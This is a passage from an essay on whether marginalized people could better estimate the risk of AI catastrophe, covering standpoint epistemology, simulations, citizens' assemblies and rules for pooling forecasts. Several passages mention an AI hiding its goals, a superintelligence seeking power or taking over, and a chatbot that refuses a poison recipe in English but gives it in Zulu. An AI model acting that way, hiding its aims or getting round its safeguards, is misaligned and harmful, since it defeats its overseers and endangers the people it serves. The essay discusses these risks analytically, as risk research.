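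If applicants start at 8% and classmates who didn't apply start at 3%, the fellowship can't have caused that five-point gap. If the lottery winners later reach 14% and the losers 9%, the fellowship has added about five points, and the losers' one-point rise reflects whatever else happened in those two years. Researchers could also check whether applicants from poorer families started lower or changed their estimates less.

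Such a study wouldn't show whether 3% or 14% is closer to the truth. A fellowship might raise people's estimates by teaching them good arguments or by surrounding them with friends who worry about AI. To debunk the higher figure, a critic would have to show that the fellows' estimates would have risen just as much if AI were safe. Researchers could test this in part by giving some fellows a flawed argument that AI is dangerous and others a flawed argument that it is safe, then counting how often each group found the flaw.

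## Whether marginalized people would know more about a danger without precedent

Suppose the lottery study found that fellows from poor families ended up with a p(doom) of 20% and fellows from rich families with 10%. Social position would make a difference to the forecasts, but trusting the poorer fellows more would still require a reason to think they were closer to the truth. Feminist philosophers have offered two kinds of reason for bringing more women and subordinated people into science, which Jeong (2024) compares in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*. One is that a group may do better when its members differ. The other, the epistemic advantage thesis, is that the newcomers may know things the others don't. Its defenders developed it by thinking about factories, housework and racism, which people had lived with for a long time, whereas nobody has lived with a superintelligence.

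### What the advantage covers

Most defenders limit the advantage to knowledge of society. Tanesini explains in *Standpoint Then and Now* that this is where the interests of different groups are most likely to affect what people believe. A landlord and a tenant may disagree about why the boiler hasn't been repaired, for example, though they have no reason to disagree about the boiling point of water. Hundleby sets a looser limit in *Thinking Outside-In*, saying that reflecting on marginalized people's experiences improves our understanding of the world "especially in its social dimensions".

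Hundleby gives the example of concepts that feminists developed, such as "sexual harassment" and "marital rape", which helped researchers recognize that rapists tend to be acquaintances of their victims rather than strangers. Warnings about dark alleys had given people a badly mistaken picture of the risk. This is probably the best precedent for the idea that marginalized people could correct a forecast. But women had an enormous number of actual cases to compare, and researchers could count them.

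Marginalized people are usually said to have an advantage in knowledge because they have more experience of how power works, more motive to notice it, and a need to understand the world of the powerful as well as their own. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so the first reason doesn't apply to it. The second applies only partly. A billionaire has as much reason as anyone to avoid being killed, so poor people have no special motive to find out whether AI is lethal. However, Tanesini says that powerful people may have selfish reasons not to know certain things. An executive whose fortune depends on releasing a model next month has a selfish reason not to look into a bad test result, while the contractor who ran the test may not.

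People who need to understand two worlds become what the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins called "outsiders within". One example is Blanche, the Black maid in Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, who works for a white family that hardly notices her and learns enough by listening to them to solve a series of murders. Somebody who cleans an AI company's offices, or labels its data for low pay, could similarly learn things about its managers that they would rather keep quiet. But Blanche understands her employers because she has spent years among people like them, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligent machines.

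### Whether others could learn the same things

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about the systems that oppress them, because they usually have more relevant experience and more motivation. But he thinks other people could acquire the same knowledge if they had enough contact with the evidence and cared enough about it. He denies that the oppressed have an advantage in principle, except in some cases where what an experience feels like is relevant.

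An example from the philosopher Briana Toole, which Milanovich (2025) discusses in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, makes Dror's view attractive. Two students, Elsabeth and Janie, answer a survey about whether their Manhattan college building is accessible. Janie says it seems fine. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair and often has to wait for somebody to open a door, because her classroom's floor has no automatic door buttons. She can tell the college what to fix. Milanovich adds that if Elsabeth hired a full-time assistant, the assistant would gradually come to see the building much as she does.

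The best reply to Dror is that a contingent advantage can still be large and lasting. Janie could spend a term going everywhere with Elsabeth, but she almost certainly won't, and the college has to decide now whose survey answers to rely on. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, notes that social location could also be a proxy for sources of advantage that we can't observe. For example, if all you know about two students is that one uses a wheelchair, it's sensible to ask her about the doors.

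Milanovich instead objects that Dror conflates what people learn from a social location with what they learn from a standpoint. Elsabeth learns from her social location where the doors are difficult. If she and other students worked out why the college had tolerated those doors for so long and discounted complaints about them, they would have begun to develop a standpoint.

Dror's version is more useful for a forecaster because it gives her specific things to look for. A lawyer who handled hundreds of Robodebt complaints might know more about how the department behaved than any single person who received a notice. Dror's version also gives a fairly clear answer about superintelligence, since a person's social position can stand in for experience only if people in that position have had the experience.

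### How being ignored could help

In *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, Jingyi Wu (2022) proposed a source of advantage that doesn't depend on special experience. Wu used computer simulations to test whether a group could become better informed simply because another group ignored it.

The simulated people are like doctors choosing between two drugs. They all know that drug A works half the time. Wu set drug B to work slightly better, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each doctor starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round she prescribes B if her credence is above 50% and A otherwise, shares her results, and updates by Bayes' rule. She learns nothing from prescribing A, because she already knows how often it works. If all the doctors stop prescribing B, they never find out that it is better.

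Wu then divided the doctors into two groups. The marginalized doctors learn from everybody's results. The dominant doctors learn only from one another's.

An example shows why this can help the doctors whom the others ignore. Say B works 60% of the time if it is the better drug and 40% if it is the worse one, so that each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. Four doctors, two in each group, all start 60% confident that B is better, or at odds of 3 to 2. In the first round both marginalized doctors see B fail, while the dominant doctors see one success and one failure. If all four shared everything, one success and three failures would lower them all to 40%, and they would abandon the better drug for good. But the dominant doctors ignore the other two, and their own success and failure cancel out, so they stay at 60% and prescribe B again.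 The marginalized doctors drop to 40% and switch to A, but they keep reading the dominant doctors' results. If B now succeeds twice, they return to 60% and start prescribing it again.

The marginalized doctors also do better than the dominant ones. If the dominant group finds out that B is better, the marginalized group will eventually learn it from them. If only the marginalized group finds out, the dominant group never hears about it.

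Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with 3 to 18 people. The marginalized group reached the truth more often and faster than the dominant group. Except when the problem was easy, it also did so more often than a community in which everybody listened to everybody. The community as a whole did worse, because the dominant group more often failed to reach the truth. When Wu varied the model so that people had contacts mostly in their own group, the marginalized people were still right more often, even with fewer contacts than the dominant people, but they were not always faster.

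In another variation, the dominant group discounted the marginalized group's evidence but didn't ignore it. With a heavy discount, a success that should raise a doctor's credence from 50% to 60% raises it only to 52%. The two groups then always ended up agreeing, but the marginalized group reached the truth sooner.

These results depend on several assumptions, some of which Wu (2023) discusses in *Those Who Know Better*, the dissertation that reprints the article. In the model, everyone faces the same problem, but in real life the police, for example, may treat two groups very differently. Marginalized people in the model can also see the dominant group's evidence. In a comment on Wu's post for the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman points out that people shut out of education may lack that access, in which case the model doesn't apply to them.

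The condition about access matters a great deal for AI because the companies keep much of their evidence private. Wu notes that the same model describes industrial scientists who read academic research but don't share their own, and who end up better informed as a result. AI companies are in much the same position, so applying the model to AI forecasting might suggest that they have the advantage.

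An even greater difficulty is that the model needs repeated trials. Wu's simulated people all draw their starting credences at random from the same range, so before the first trial neither group is better informed. Forecasters of extinction have had no trials yet. Trials wouldn't help them much, because if a failure killed everyone, people would only have successes to share.

The model fits smaller questions about AI much better. Company researchers and outside testers might, for example, both compare two methods of catching deceptive AI systems. If the company researchers publish their own results but ignore the testers' results, the testers could well find out first which method works.

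### Who decides that a standpoint has been won

Wu's marginalized doctors gain their advantage without any political struggle. Liam Kofi Bright thinks standpoint theorists should drop the requirement of struggle. In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), he defends what he calls a naive version of the theory, inspired by the sociologist W.E.B. Du Bois. In this version, a marginalized group's standpoint on a question is roughly the view that would win a vote among the members the question affects. Bright argues that under certain conditions, which real oppression often meets, other people ought to defer to the group's majority view on questions that matter to the group.

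Bright relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, that figure falls to about 16%, so Bright needs some reason to think that the voters are better than chance.

He objects to the achievement thesis because somebody has to decide who has achieved a standpoint. Educated leaders can too easily decide that the group's true standpoint is, in his words, "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Members who disagree then seem not to have struggled enough, and nobody needs to find out what most of the group believes.

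Milanovich answers that marginalized people can believe propaganda like anyone else, and can accept other people's contempt for them. A leader who only represents the majority cannot challenge such beliefs. Elsabeth and most other disabled students at her college might be ashamed of needing help with doors. If they asked where the shame comes from, they could learn something about the college that a vote would not reveal. They might also find that trans students share their need for safe and accessible bathrooms.

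According to Milanovich, the community largely decides what counts as an achievement by applying its own standards in continuing discussion. Members can revise the result, and an analysis that doesn't fit their experience has failed. This makes the thesis less dogmatic than Bright suggests. But Bright could still ask who speaks most in those discussions, and Milanovich grants that the theory does not guarantee against exclusion.

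Suppose 70% of a delivery company's drivers think its new AI scheduling system is harmless, while a few organizers who have studied the system expect it to cause accidents. Bright would go with the majority. Milanovich would give more weight to the organizers' analysis, as long as it accounted for what the other drivers had seen. A year of accident reports could show who was right, and after several such disputes we'd know which group was more reliable.

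Nothing similar could settle a disagreement about extinction. We also have no particular reason to think that a driver or an organizer is more likely than not to be right about whether a superintelligence would seek power. Bright's argument is about deferring to people on questions that oppression makes especially important to them, and extinction matters as much to everyone else as it does to drivers.

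### Experience and imagination

Even people with plenty of relevant experience have to work out what it means. In *Sight Beyond Site*, Hester (2024) warns feminists against assuming that living through something is enough to understand it. As evidence, she cites the consciousness-raising groups of the 1970s, which would have been unnecessary if women had understood their situation just by being in it.

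Hester also argues that no one experiences a whole social system. A woman may experience a rent increase and a wage cut in the same month, but she needs abstract reasoning to connect them to a national economy. Hester calls this ability to think beyond one's own situation "alienation" and considers it good. She worries that people who are told to speak only from experience will leave every problem to whoever it affects most directly. Nobody has experienced superintelligence, so under that rule nobody could speak about it.

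Everyone who forecasts an unprecedented danger therefore has to imagine it, and Hester thinks being marginalized may be good training for the imagination. People of colour who grow up with films made mainly for white audiences get a lot of practice finding something of themselves in stories about other people. White critics get less practice, and sometimes assume that a film by a person of colour isn't meant for them.

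I doubt this skill would help much with AI. The viewer learns to look past differences to something human that she shares with the characters, but she might share nothing human with a superintelligence. Hester acknowledges that people often deal with unfamiliar things by fitting them into what they already know. Somebody whose ancestors lost their land to colonists may imagine a superintelligence as a colonist, much as a programmer may imagine it as an extremely clever programmer. Relying on the familiar in this way could mislead them both.

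### The parts of a forecast

An estimate of p(doom) combines judgments about how AI systems will behave, how companies and states will behave, and how harms will build up and spread. Marginalized people could have an advantage in only one of these.

Marginalized people are least likely to have an advantage in predicting how AI systems behave. Whether a model will hide its goals depends on things like its training, and people who can run experiments on it are best placed to find out. Outsiders sometimes notice faults that engineers miss. A Zulu speaker might discover that a chatbot refuses to explain in English how to make a poison but explains it in Zulu. This advantage comes from knowing the language, so a rich engineer who spoke Zulu would have it too.

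Researchers could test for a broader advantage by giving people from different backgrounds the same technical training and asking them to predict the results of safety tests on new models. If people from marginalized backgrounds made better predictions for one model after another, their predictions about the next model would deserve more trust. But their predictions about a superintelligence might deserve little more trust than anyone else's, because it could behave quite unlike the models in the tests.

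The case that marginalized people would know more is much stronger for companies and states, because these are organizations of people with power over others. What the Robodebt claimants learned about a government could substantially change a forecast. If a claimant persuaded the forecaster in the earlier calculation to raise the chance that people fail to stop a misaligned superintelligence from 40% to 60%, the total would rise from 9.6% to 14.4%.

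However, people who suffer from an institution's failures may get a skewed view of how often it fails. Suppose a department corrects 90 of every 100 errors after the first complaint, and the people affected by the other ten meet in a support group. They can explain better than anybody how the department ignores complaints, but they are likely to overestimate how often it does, because everyone in the group has been ignored.

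The advantage also depends on which decision the forecast is about. A data labeller may know that managers don't read complaints from contractors, but a well-paid safety researcher who attends meetings about release dates can probably better predict whether the company will delay a dangerous model.

Researchers could test this with questions that resolve within a year or so. They might ask whether a company will postpone a model that fails a safety test, or whether a government will suspend an automated system after a court rules against it. They could then compare the Brier scores of people who had fought such institutions, the institutions' employees, and superforecasters. They should also include lawyers and caseworkers who know the institutions well but haven't been harmed by them. If the lawyers did as well as their clients, Dror would be right that other people can acquire the advantage.

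Knowledge of how harms build up and spread matters more for some kinds of catastrophe than for others. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, "decisive", and a collapse that follows years of smaller harms "accumulative".

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use them together to attack power grids. Surveillance is widespread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but each can make the others worse. For example, people who have stopped believing official announcements may ignore instructions during a blackout.

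Kasirzadeh argues from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, rather than from standpoint theory. But the distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes helps show where an epistemic advantage could arise. A decisive catastrophe may kill people too quickly for anyone to learn from being harmed early. An accumulative catastrophe would take years, and poor people would probably be the first to suffer many of its harms, as they were with Robodebt. They would have both the experience and the motive to notice that something was going wrong.

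Marginalized people would be less well placed to judge whether a harm would spread. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, a small disturbance passes through connected systems and feedback amplifies it until, at some threshold, the whole arrangement changes abruptly. A person who has lost her benefits because of a faulty program knows a lot about one such disturbance. But she can't see the connections between welfare offices, banks and power grids any better than anyone else can, and she would need the abstract reasoning that Hester defends to work them out. An economist might understand those connections better but never have heard about the faulty program.

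Researchers could at least test how well early warnings predict failure. They could review automated systems that governments and companies introduced in the past twenty years and check which ones drew early complaints from the people subject to them. Suppose that early complaints preceded 90% of the serious failures, but also occurred with 30% of the systems that turned out fine. If one system in ten fails seriously, an early complaint raises the chance of failure from 10% to 25%. That would be useful to know, especially if official audits did worse. But each complaint would be a warning about one system, and none of the past cases would include a series of failures that brought down civilization, so the claimants and the economist would both have to guess how much another Robodebt should add to p(doom).

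## What wider participation would change in a risk estimate

People can take part in a risk estimate by choosing the outcome to forecast, supplying evidence and scenarios, giving a probability, or deciding how much risk is tolerable. Someone with every right to be heard on one of these tasks may have little to contribute to another. The claimant and the economist could therefore both improve a forecast even if they disagreed about how much another Robodebt should count.

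### Choosing the outcome

Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell per million tons of coal but rose per thousand miners. Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson, who made the comparison in 1982, pointed out that a government that needs a certain amount of coal may prefer to count deaths per ton, while a union leader may prefer deaths per miner. More data wouldn't settle which measure to use, because the government and the union leader disagree about what matters.

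AI forecasters face the same kind of choice. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while people survive and even prosper. They argue that each outcome needs its own evidence. Whether a comfortable life with no say in the future would be a catastrophe depends on what people value, and an alignment researcher has no more authority on that question than a nurse does.

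Definitions can hide value judgements. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave catastrophic harm at least a 10% chance within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming business as usual. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina would qualify because it did about $125 billion of damage, although it killed fewer than 2,000 people. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent also implies that one death is as bad as a loss of $100,000, which many people would reject if asked. The experts thought that AI users and the general public were among the most vulnerable to these risks, but the study didn't survey the public.

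### What members of the public chose

For *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants chose between pairs of statements, each of which completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". They could also add their own statements. After moderation, the pool held 136 statements, 92 written by the organizers and 44 by participants.

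The five most popular statements all came from participants. The most popular was that people should fully understand AI systems, and that relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The organizers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance scored highest on average, and misuse was the highest-scoring type of risk. "Advanced AI", which included machines taking over, came sixth.

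We can infer little from the sixth-place ranking about how likely the participants thought a takeover was, because nobody asked them for probabilities. A person who expects a takeover might still vote for better oversight as the best protection against it. The wording of the statements also matters. The statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" finished third from last, but voters may have disliked the comparison more than the idea of strict rules.

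People can think a danger is likely without making it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The title is a bit unfair, since people may care a great deal about a danger but doubt that their vote will affect it.

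People who have several days to discuss AI may also concentrate on other problems. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized in November 2025. The organizers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to give up four days. A weighted lottery picked 40 of the volunteers. They listened to experts and politicians, identified eight groups of issues, and cut these to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI output, and responsible use.

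Neither extinction nor loss of control was among the five, although 63% of the people surveyed beforehand had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The worry does appear in the preamble to the assembly's proposals, where the assembly calls AI a "good servant, bad master" and asks for limits on what it can decide by itself. Perhaps the members preferred problems that a Swiss government could act on. The programme may also have influenced them. It covered how AI works, the resources it uses, Swiss projects and regulation, but listed no session on catastrophe. On average, the members viewed AI more favourably after the assembly than before.

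A peace group's "AI Risk Inquiry" did take AI risk as its whole subject. Its participants met for five weeks and agreed their recommendations by consensus, according to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), but the first item on their list was the water and energy that data centres use. People who give five weeks to a peace group's inquiry are unlikely to be a cross-section of the public, so this is weak evidence of what a random group would say. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation among 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, but the participants discussed a consumer protection law.

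### Supplying evidence and scenarios

Overreliance on AI could be a route to catastrophe, though it might sound like a minor complaint beside extinction. One of the six American participants who later met OpenAI feared that governments and others would come to depend on AI for every decision until people "lose control over our life". Sienicki and Sienicki describe much the same process, in which people hand over authority a little at a time until they have no realistic way to take it back. A forecaster who had thought only of a sudden takeover could have learned of this route from that participant.

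A scenario still needs evidence at each step. Evidence that people use chatbots too much doesn't show that they or their governments would be unable to stop. An economist or an engineer may have to find out whether a hospital could go back to working without AI, and how long that would take.

A representative sample is also a poor way to search for specialized knowledge. A thousand randomly chosen Americans would include about a dozen nurses and almost certainly nobody who runs the control room of a power grid. A forecaster who wants to know how long hospitals would last in a blackout should look for people who know, even if they all come from one town. If one engineer can show that the backup generators share a faulty part, that is enough, even if the other 999 people have never thought about generators. The epistemic advantage thesis gives a reason to search among people whom institutions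 have failed, though it is best supported for knowledge of those institutions.

### When different forecasts help

Asking more people for probabilities has a mathematical argument behind it, which Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. (This is a different result from the one about problem solvers that Cremer and Kemp used.) It says that

(average forecast − truth)² = average of (each forecast − truth)² − average of (each forecast − average forecast)².

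The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose three people predict how many weeks a department will take to suspend a faulty automated system. They predict 4, 10 and 16 weeks, an average of 10. The department takes 12. Their squared errors are 64, 4 and 16, which average 28. Their forecasts differ from the average forecast by 6, 0 and 6, so the variance is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. The difference is 28 − 24 = 4, which matches the squared error of the average forecast, since it was off by two weeks.

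The squared error of the average forecast therefore can't exceed the forecasters' average squared error. Making a panel's forecasts more different doesn't necessarily improve their average, because greater variance usually comes with greater individual errors. If the person who said 16 had said 40, the variance would have risen from 24 to 248, but the average squared error would have risen from 28 to 284. The average forecast would have been 18 weeks, which is off by six instead of two.

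The theorem is algebraic and holds for any set of numbers. The diversity in its name is the spread of the forecasts, which doesn't directly depend on who made them. If a nurse, a banker and a farmer all forecast ten weeks, their forecasts have a variance of zero, while those of three brothers who forecast 4, 10 and 16 weeks have a variance of 24. Demographic diversity improves the average forecast only if people from different backgrounds make errors that tend to cancel, and somebody has to show that they do.

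A newcomer can help without being a good forecaster. If a fourth person joins the original three and says 22 weeks, the average becomes 13, which is off by only one week, although the newcomer was further from the truth than anyone else. A newcomer who says 2 weeks is just as inaccurate but lowers the average to 8, which is off by four weeks. So a panel that knows which way its present members tend to err has a good reason to recruit people likely to err the other way. It could learn this from past forecasts on questions about government departments, but nobody can tell whether the present members are too worried about extinction or not worried enough.

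It is also unclear whether a wider group would raise or lower the average estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Afterwards, the 89 people who had answered both surveys gave a median probability of 70% that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about AI than the general public. Recruiting participants at these events would produce very different estimates from recruiting them at a bus station.

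### The rule for combining them

After a panel has settled its membership, it still has to choose a rule for combining its members' estimates. Suppose three people estimate a p(doom) of 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 12% and the median is 5%. Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The three estimates correspond to odds of 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 3 to 7. The cube root of their product is about 0.061, which corresponds to a probability of about 5.8%.

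The table shows what happens when one more person joins.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus another 30% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| The same, plus another 1% | 9.3% | 3% | 3.7% |

A panel that recruits a pessimist and takes the geometric mean of odds reports 9.0%, while one that recruits an optimist and takes the mean reports 9.3%. Anyone who saw only these figures would guess wrongly which panel had become more worried. Someone who wants to influence the result can do as much by choosing the averaging rule as by choosing the members, and the choice of rule attracts much less attention.

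Each rule gives some people more influence than others. If the person at 1% lowers their estimate to one in a million, the mean falls only from 12% to 11.7%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 5.8% to about 0.28%. The mean is sensitive to people who are very alarmed, while the geometric mean is also sensitive to people who are very dismissive. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are.

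There are respectable arguments for more than one rule. If you think one of the three people has understood AI correctly but have no idea which, you should believe the arithmetic mean, 12%. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether the panel pools before or after it learns something new, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose a laboratory makes a finding that everyone agrees is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric rule gives about 10.9% either way, while the arithmetic mean gives 19.2% if the members update before pooling and 21.4% if they pool first. External Bayesianity is a good reason to use the geometric rule if the members share their evidence and differ in their priors, but a panel can't tell from the estimates alone why its members disagree.

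### How much risk to accept

Even if people agreed on a probability, they would still have to decide what to do about it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death as about the most that a member of the public should have to bear from an industrial hazard that benefits society. Hubinger's estimate works out at around 1% a year, a hundred times that limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%. If such an event killed exactly a tenth, the average person's risk would be about 1 in 12,000 a year, just below the limit.

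An assembly of citizens could reasonably adopt that limit for AI. It could also demand a much stricter one, on the grounds that an industrial accident leaves survivors who can mourn, rebuild and learn from it. But a vote wouldn't show whether Hubinger or the panel was closer to the truth, and under this limit, whether AI development should go ahead depends on the answer. Representation matters most in setting the limit, and expertise matters most in finding out whether a technology exceeds it, as far as anyone can without a reference class.

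Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, similarly argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much danger it will accept for the sake of those values, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs specialists who can work quickly and sometimes in secret. Xiyue suggests that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether they kept to those limits. That might partly address Cremer and Kemp's worry about governments that take emergency powers and keep them.

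AI companies now make many of these decisions themselves. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that developers including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argue that evaluators whom the laboratories engage, and who use the laboratories' own thresholds, can't reassure a rival company or government. They want a citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and governments. A company knows best what its tests can detect, but that gives it no special authority to decide what chance of death other people should accept, particularly when it earns money from the product.

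Some groups set limits without probabilities, by agreeing on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas for red lines, including loss of control, human rights and the safety of children, though the participants didn't reach full consensus. People can agree on a red line without arguing over percentages, but they may still disagree about how likely a system must be to cross it before a government should act.

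### Joining analysis with deliberation

The US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, argued in *Understanding Risk* (1996) against separating the work of citizens and experts. Under such a separation, citizens choose the outcomes, experts produce the estimates and citizens then set the limits, so the two groups never have to talk to each other. In 1983 the council had recommended clearly distinguishing the scientific assessment of a risk from the political decision about it. The 1996 report, edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg, warned that even a technically excellent assessment may be useless if it answers the wrong question. For example, a careful estimate of cancer deaths won't help a town much if its main worry is whether it can still fish in the river.

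The council's remedy was to alternate between analysis and deliberation throughout. Analysis uses methods that other specialists can check. In deliberation, officials, scientists and the people affected discuss what to study, which assumptions are reasonable and what the results mean. Their discussion shapes the next round of analysis, whose results inform the next discussion.

For AI, this might lead analysts from a question they can't answer to one they can. Suppose an assembly tells its analysts that it fears permanent dependence on AI as much as extinction. The analysts break the danger into steps and report that they can't give a sensible probability for the last one, in which people lose the ability to manage without AI. The assembly then asks whether hospitals could keep that ability by working without AI for one day a month. The analysts can study this in a few hospitals. They still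 wouldn't have a p(doom), but they and the assembly would know more about one way to lower it.

The method allows values into the assessment, but risk researchers generally accept that values belong there. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition of risk as the uncertainty about and severity of an activity's consequences for "something that humans value". Under that definition, nobody can assess a risk without first deciding what is worth protecting.

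However, the method works best for cases like a polluted site, where officials can identify the people affected and an agency will make a decision at the end. Advanced AI affects everyone, and no single agency can decide about it for the world. More discussion also won't produce evidence about a superintelligence that doesn't exist. The analysts eventually have to tell the assembly how little they know, and a single percentage conveys that poorly.

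### A die with three hidden sides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers some better alternatives to P(doom). Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and you don't know what is on the others. Lohn then asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

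You can be sure that one of the six sides has a star, so Lohn says your Belief in a star, which measures the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars. The Plausibility of a star, which is the share the contrary evidence doesn't rule out, is therefore 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know, which you can't see from the single figure of 1/3.

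The figure of 1/3 also depends on a prior. Someone who gives each hidden side an even chance of having a star would say 5/12, or about 42%. Someone who had worked in the die factory and knew that no die gets more than one star would say 1/6. All three people have seen the same three sides. Their answers differ because of what they knew beforehand, which is roughly what the thesis of situated knowledge would lead us to expect.

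For AI, Lohn proposes that experts state three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. He calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. He applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose probabilities of 0.1% and 25% differed by a factor of 250. The sceptics might have meant 0.0005 for catastrophe, 0.4995 against it and 0.5 for ignorance. The concerned group might have meant 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The two groups would then see equally strong evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much anyone knows.

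Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, so this is only a possibility, and Lohn thinks their written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe. Still, the question is easy to ask. He would have policymakers keep requesting a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

Combining several people's answers again raises the problem of choosing a rule. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, treating them as independent sources gives a combined Belief of 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 0.042. Yager's rule instead treats the conflict between the experts as further ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 with a Plausibility of 0.32.

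Dempster's rule combines two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. It does so because it counts each expert as a separate piece of evidence that moves the odds down from an even chance, so 50% again serves as a hidden neutral answer. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is equivalent here to the geometric mean of odds and gives about 17%. (He describes its external Bayesianity as indifference to the order in which experts join, but the property is indifference to whether pooling comes before or after updating.) He admits that it is an important shortcoming that the available rules give such different results.

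Wilson and colleagues describe simpler tools with a similar purpose. An assessor can give a range, such as 25% to 50%, and say whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. A reader who saw "1% to 30%, weak knowledge" would be less likely to mistake the estimate for a measurement.

These tools partly answer Haraway's "god trick" objection to claims to see everything, since an expert who reports 0.998 for ignorance is hardly making such a claim. Critics can also question the specific numbers, for instance by asking why a forecaster believes there is so little evidence that catastrophe won't happen.

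But they don't show the forecaster's standpoint. Somebody has to decide what counts as evidence, and an analyst who uses Lohn's method may also scale down an expert's answer according to how reliable the expert seems. If the analyst gave a company's chief scientist a reliability of 80% and a Robodebt claimant 30%, that judgement would affect the result but might never be reported with it. The die is also a simpler case than AI, because everyone knows that it has six sides. Nobody has a complete list of what could happen with AI, so even a figure for ignorance depends on somebody's idea of what there is to know.

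### Who sets the question

Many supporters of participation say it is needed to make decisions about AI legitimate. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies warns of a public backlash without it. Critics of participation worry that consulting people can make a decision look more legitimate than it is. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, used the word "tokenism" to criticize officials who often invited poor residents to comment on plans they had no power to change.

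The Collective Intelligence Project's exercise is open to this objection. It gave participants an unfinished sentence about "making AI safe", which presupposed that companies would go on building AI. One participant wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The moderators removed the statement because they couldn't act on it, so others who might have agreed never had the chance to vote on it. OpenAI had promised only to consider the results and respond. In its response, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but otherwise mostly described work it was already doing.

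The same worry applies, in a milder form, to the Swiss assembly. One of its proposals is long-term public funding for AI research, with EPFL named among the possible recipients, and the EPFL AI Center had organized and hosted the assembly and given the opening lecture. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and may well have supported the funding whoever the host was, but it would be easier to be sure of this if another organization had hosted.

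A survey that asked a thousand ordinary people for their p(doom) could have the same effect if readers forgot that a few researchers had chosen which outcome and date to ask about and how to combine the answers.

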